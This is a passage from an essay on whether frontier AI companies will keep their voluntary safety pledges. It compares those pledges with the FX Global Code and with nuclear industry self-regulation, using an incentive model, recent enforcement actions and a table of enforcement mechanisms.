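By the time the FX Global Code came out, the biggest dealers had paid billions of dollars in fines, and several had agreed to plead guilty to crimes. Banks already knew that rigging a benchmark could be expensive, so the Code could concentrate on lesser practices, such as delays during last look. Firms also had recent proof that authorities would act if conduct got bad enough.

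AI companies, by contrast, made their pledges before anyone had punished a developer for the kind of danger the pledges cover. The nearest equivalent to the currency prosecutions is the formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in August 2026. At the end of September, his office reported that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

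Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November. The suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*). No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, other developers will see what a court can do to a company that is careless during testing, even before it has sold the model.

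Companies already worry enough about such cases to mention them to investors. Anthropic warned in the documents for its share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report cited by Duball.

The model gives a rough idea of how large a fine would have to be to remove the advantage of breaking the pledge. For the AI company in the table, with a δ of 0.9, keeping the pledge is worth 100 in today's money and breaking it is worth about 142.5. A single fine, paid when others catch the company after four periods, would have to be about 65. That is six and a half periods of honest profit, or more than two periods of the profit from cheating. California's $1 million penalty would be far smaller than this for a company that earns billions, although bad publicity and lost customers would add to it.

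### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is competitors. It keeps k at 10 whatever anyone else does, but a rival that breaks its own pledge may release a better AI model sooner and take customers from the company that waited.

If this lowers k from 10 to 7 and changes nothing else, the AI company would need a δ of about 0.99 instead of 0.96, and the dealer would need 0.80 instead of 0.20. If k fell below 6, a company that kept its promise would earn less than one caught breaking it, and no amount of patience would make the promise worth keeping. This is why several AI companies have tied their promises to what their rivals do.

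A currency dealer can profit from a rival's misconduct, because clients who notice the cheating may move their trades to a dealer that doesn't cheat. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee lists a competitive edge among the benefits of signing on to its code. AI customers have less reason to reward caution, because a rushed model may still serve them well in everyday use.

Some of the harm that frontier AI could do can't be undone. A bank can compensate a client for a bad price, and a court can order it to, but nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic started by an AI-designed virus. A punishment that begins four periods later would come too late for them. The model also includes only the company's profits. A breach that earns a developer an extra 20 could impose losses in the thousands on everyone else, so a promise that the company profits from keeping may still be far too weak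 to protect the public.

The model also depends on somebody punishing breaches that become known. This can't be taken for granted even in the currency market, where few firms were prepared to trade less with a counterparty that hadn't signed.

### Few developers, closely watched

Frontier AI has a clear advantage over the currency market because so few companies matter. Six signed the White House accord. A small watchdog can read every company's framework and check it against every major release, but nobody could do the same for every firm on the currency index.

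The Midas Project already does some of this work. In September 2026, it pointed out that OpenAI had released new models without publishing the risk assessments the company had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The missing documents were easy to notice because there were few companies to check.

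Bargaining is also easier in a small group. That same month, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all agreed within days that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. If both companies follow through, T could become much shorter, because outsiders would no longer have to wait for an accident or a leak.

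Public attention also helps. The agreement on slowing down followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning about the dangers of AI, which drew wide coverage. Few people outside finance would notice if a currency trader resigned over last look. But attention doesn't always make companies keep their pledges. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) reports that an outside review that summer had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols.

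Having so few developers also has drawbacks. One reckless AI developer can change the position of all the others, whereas a currency market can carry on after losing one bad dealer. Any agreement among American companies also leaves out their Chinese competitors, and Amodei acknowledged that it would be difficult to get China's cooperation.

Regular contact among a few firms can help them keep harmful promises as well as good ones. The traders in the "Cartel" dealt with each other constantly and had good reasons to keep their word to one another. A competition lawyer might see an agreement among AI companies to slow down as one to restrict supply. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption from competition law before working on safety. That is probably right for sharing test methods, but much less certain for a joint limit on how fast companies build new models.

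### Would a disaster at one company hurt them all?

The best argument for expecting AI companies to police each other is that they share a reputation. After an accident, the public may not distinguish between the company that caused it and the ones that were careful.

American nuclear power is the standard example. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the backlash hurt every operator in the country. Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* how the industry then transformed its safety standards, largely by regulating itself. The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements.

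INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it has had strong outside support. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that operators must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's own insurer, and that INPO's inspections affect their premiums. The federal regulator can also take away a plant's licence. In one case, when peer pressure alone had evidently not been enough, INPO brought about the removal of two top executives at a plant's owner by passing damaging information to that regulator.

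Two details in Trout's account make the story less encouraging. In 1975 Congress had made all the operators share the cost of a major accident, but that shared financial interest was not enough to make them act early. They built an effective system of self-regulation only after an accident had happened. A shared reputation also gives firms a reason to keep bad news quiet, as well as a reason to prevent accidents. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing information about both companies began to come out, other operators pressed them to settle.

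Each company also bears only part of the damage it causes to the group. If a disaster would cost five equally large AI companies 100 in total, the careless one loses 20 and the other four lose 80, so it will take less care than the group would want. Its incentive to take care is still stronger than in the currency market, where a small signatory bears almost none of the damage to the market's reputation. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. He favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably through an insurer the developers own jointly.

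In a broader comparison, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power using evidence that included accident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. They conclude that industry bodies were key to improving safety in both industries, and that voluntary schemes can play an important part in AI. They don't leave everything to the companies, though, and direct two of their seven recommendations at national regulators.

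The comparison with nuclear power applies quite well to sharing reports of accidents and near misses, and to letting experienced people from one company inspect another's procedures. It applies much less well to a promise to hold back a product. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a less careful rival, as an AI company that pauses might.

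Safety is also easier to recognise in the older industries. Plane crashes are easy to identify, and regulators can count them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, lists several reasons AI is harder to regulate, including the opacity of the models and uncertainty about what the safety goals should be. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Associated Press that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate "significant AI failures".

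The Hugging Face break-in did far less damage than Three Mile Island, but the reaction to it was similar in one way. Within weeks, the break-in had turned OpenAI from an opponent of California's SB 53 into a supporter, and by late August the company was asking the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have had several motives, since a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

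### Which mechanisms have what they need?

| Mechanism in the market codes | Condition it needs | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | A common text to sign | Partly. The EU has one, but under the Seoul commitments each company writes its own framework. |
| Clients checking their own trades | Breaches that show up in clients' records | No, for the severe risks. |
| Trading partners taking business elsewhere | Frequent dealings, and rivals that behave better | Mostly no. Contracts between developers are few and large, and rivals' pledges have similar gaps. |
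| Central banks' deadlines | A public customer that wants the promise kept, and a promise that costs little | Partly. Governments are customers, but the Pentagon wanted fewer limits, and the hardest promises are expensive. |
| Membership rules | A body that can withdraw something valuable | Not yet. |
| A regulator's endorsement | A legal duty that the code helps to define | Yes in the EU, but not in Britain. |
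| Fines and prosecutions | Laws that cover the worst conduct, with penalties larger than the gain | Partly. California has sued OpenAI, and the EU can impose large fines but hasn't yet done so. |
| Pressure from other firms | A shared reputation, and a way to see what the others are doing | Partly. Developers share a reputation, but outside access to their work is only beginning. |
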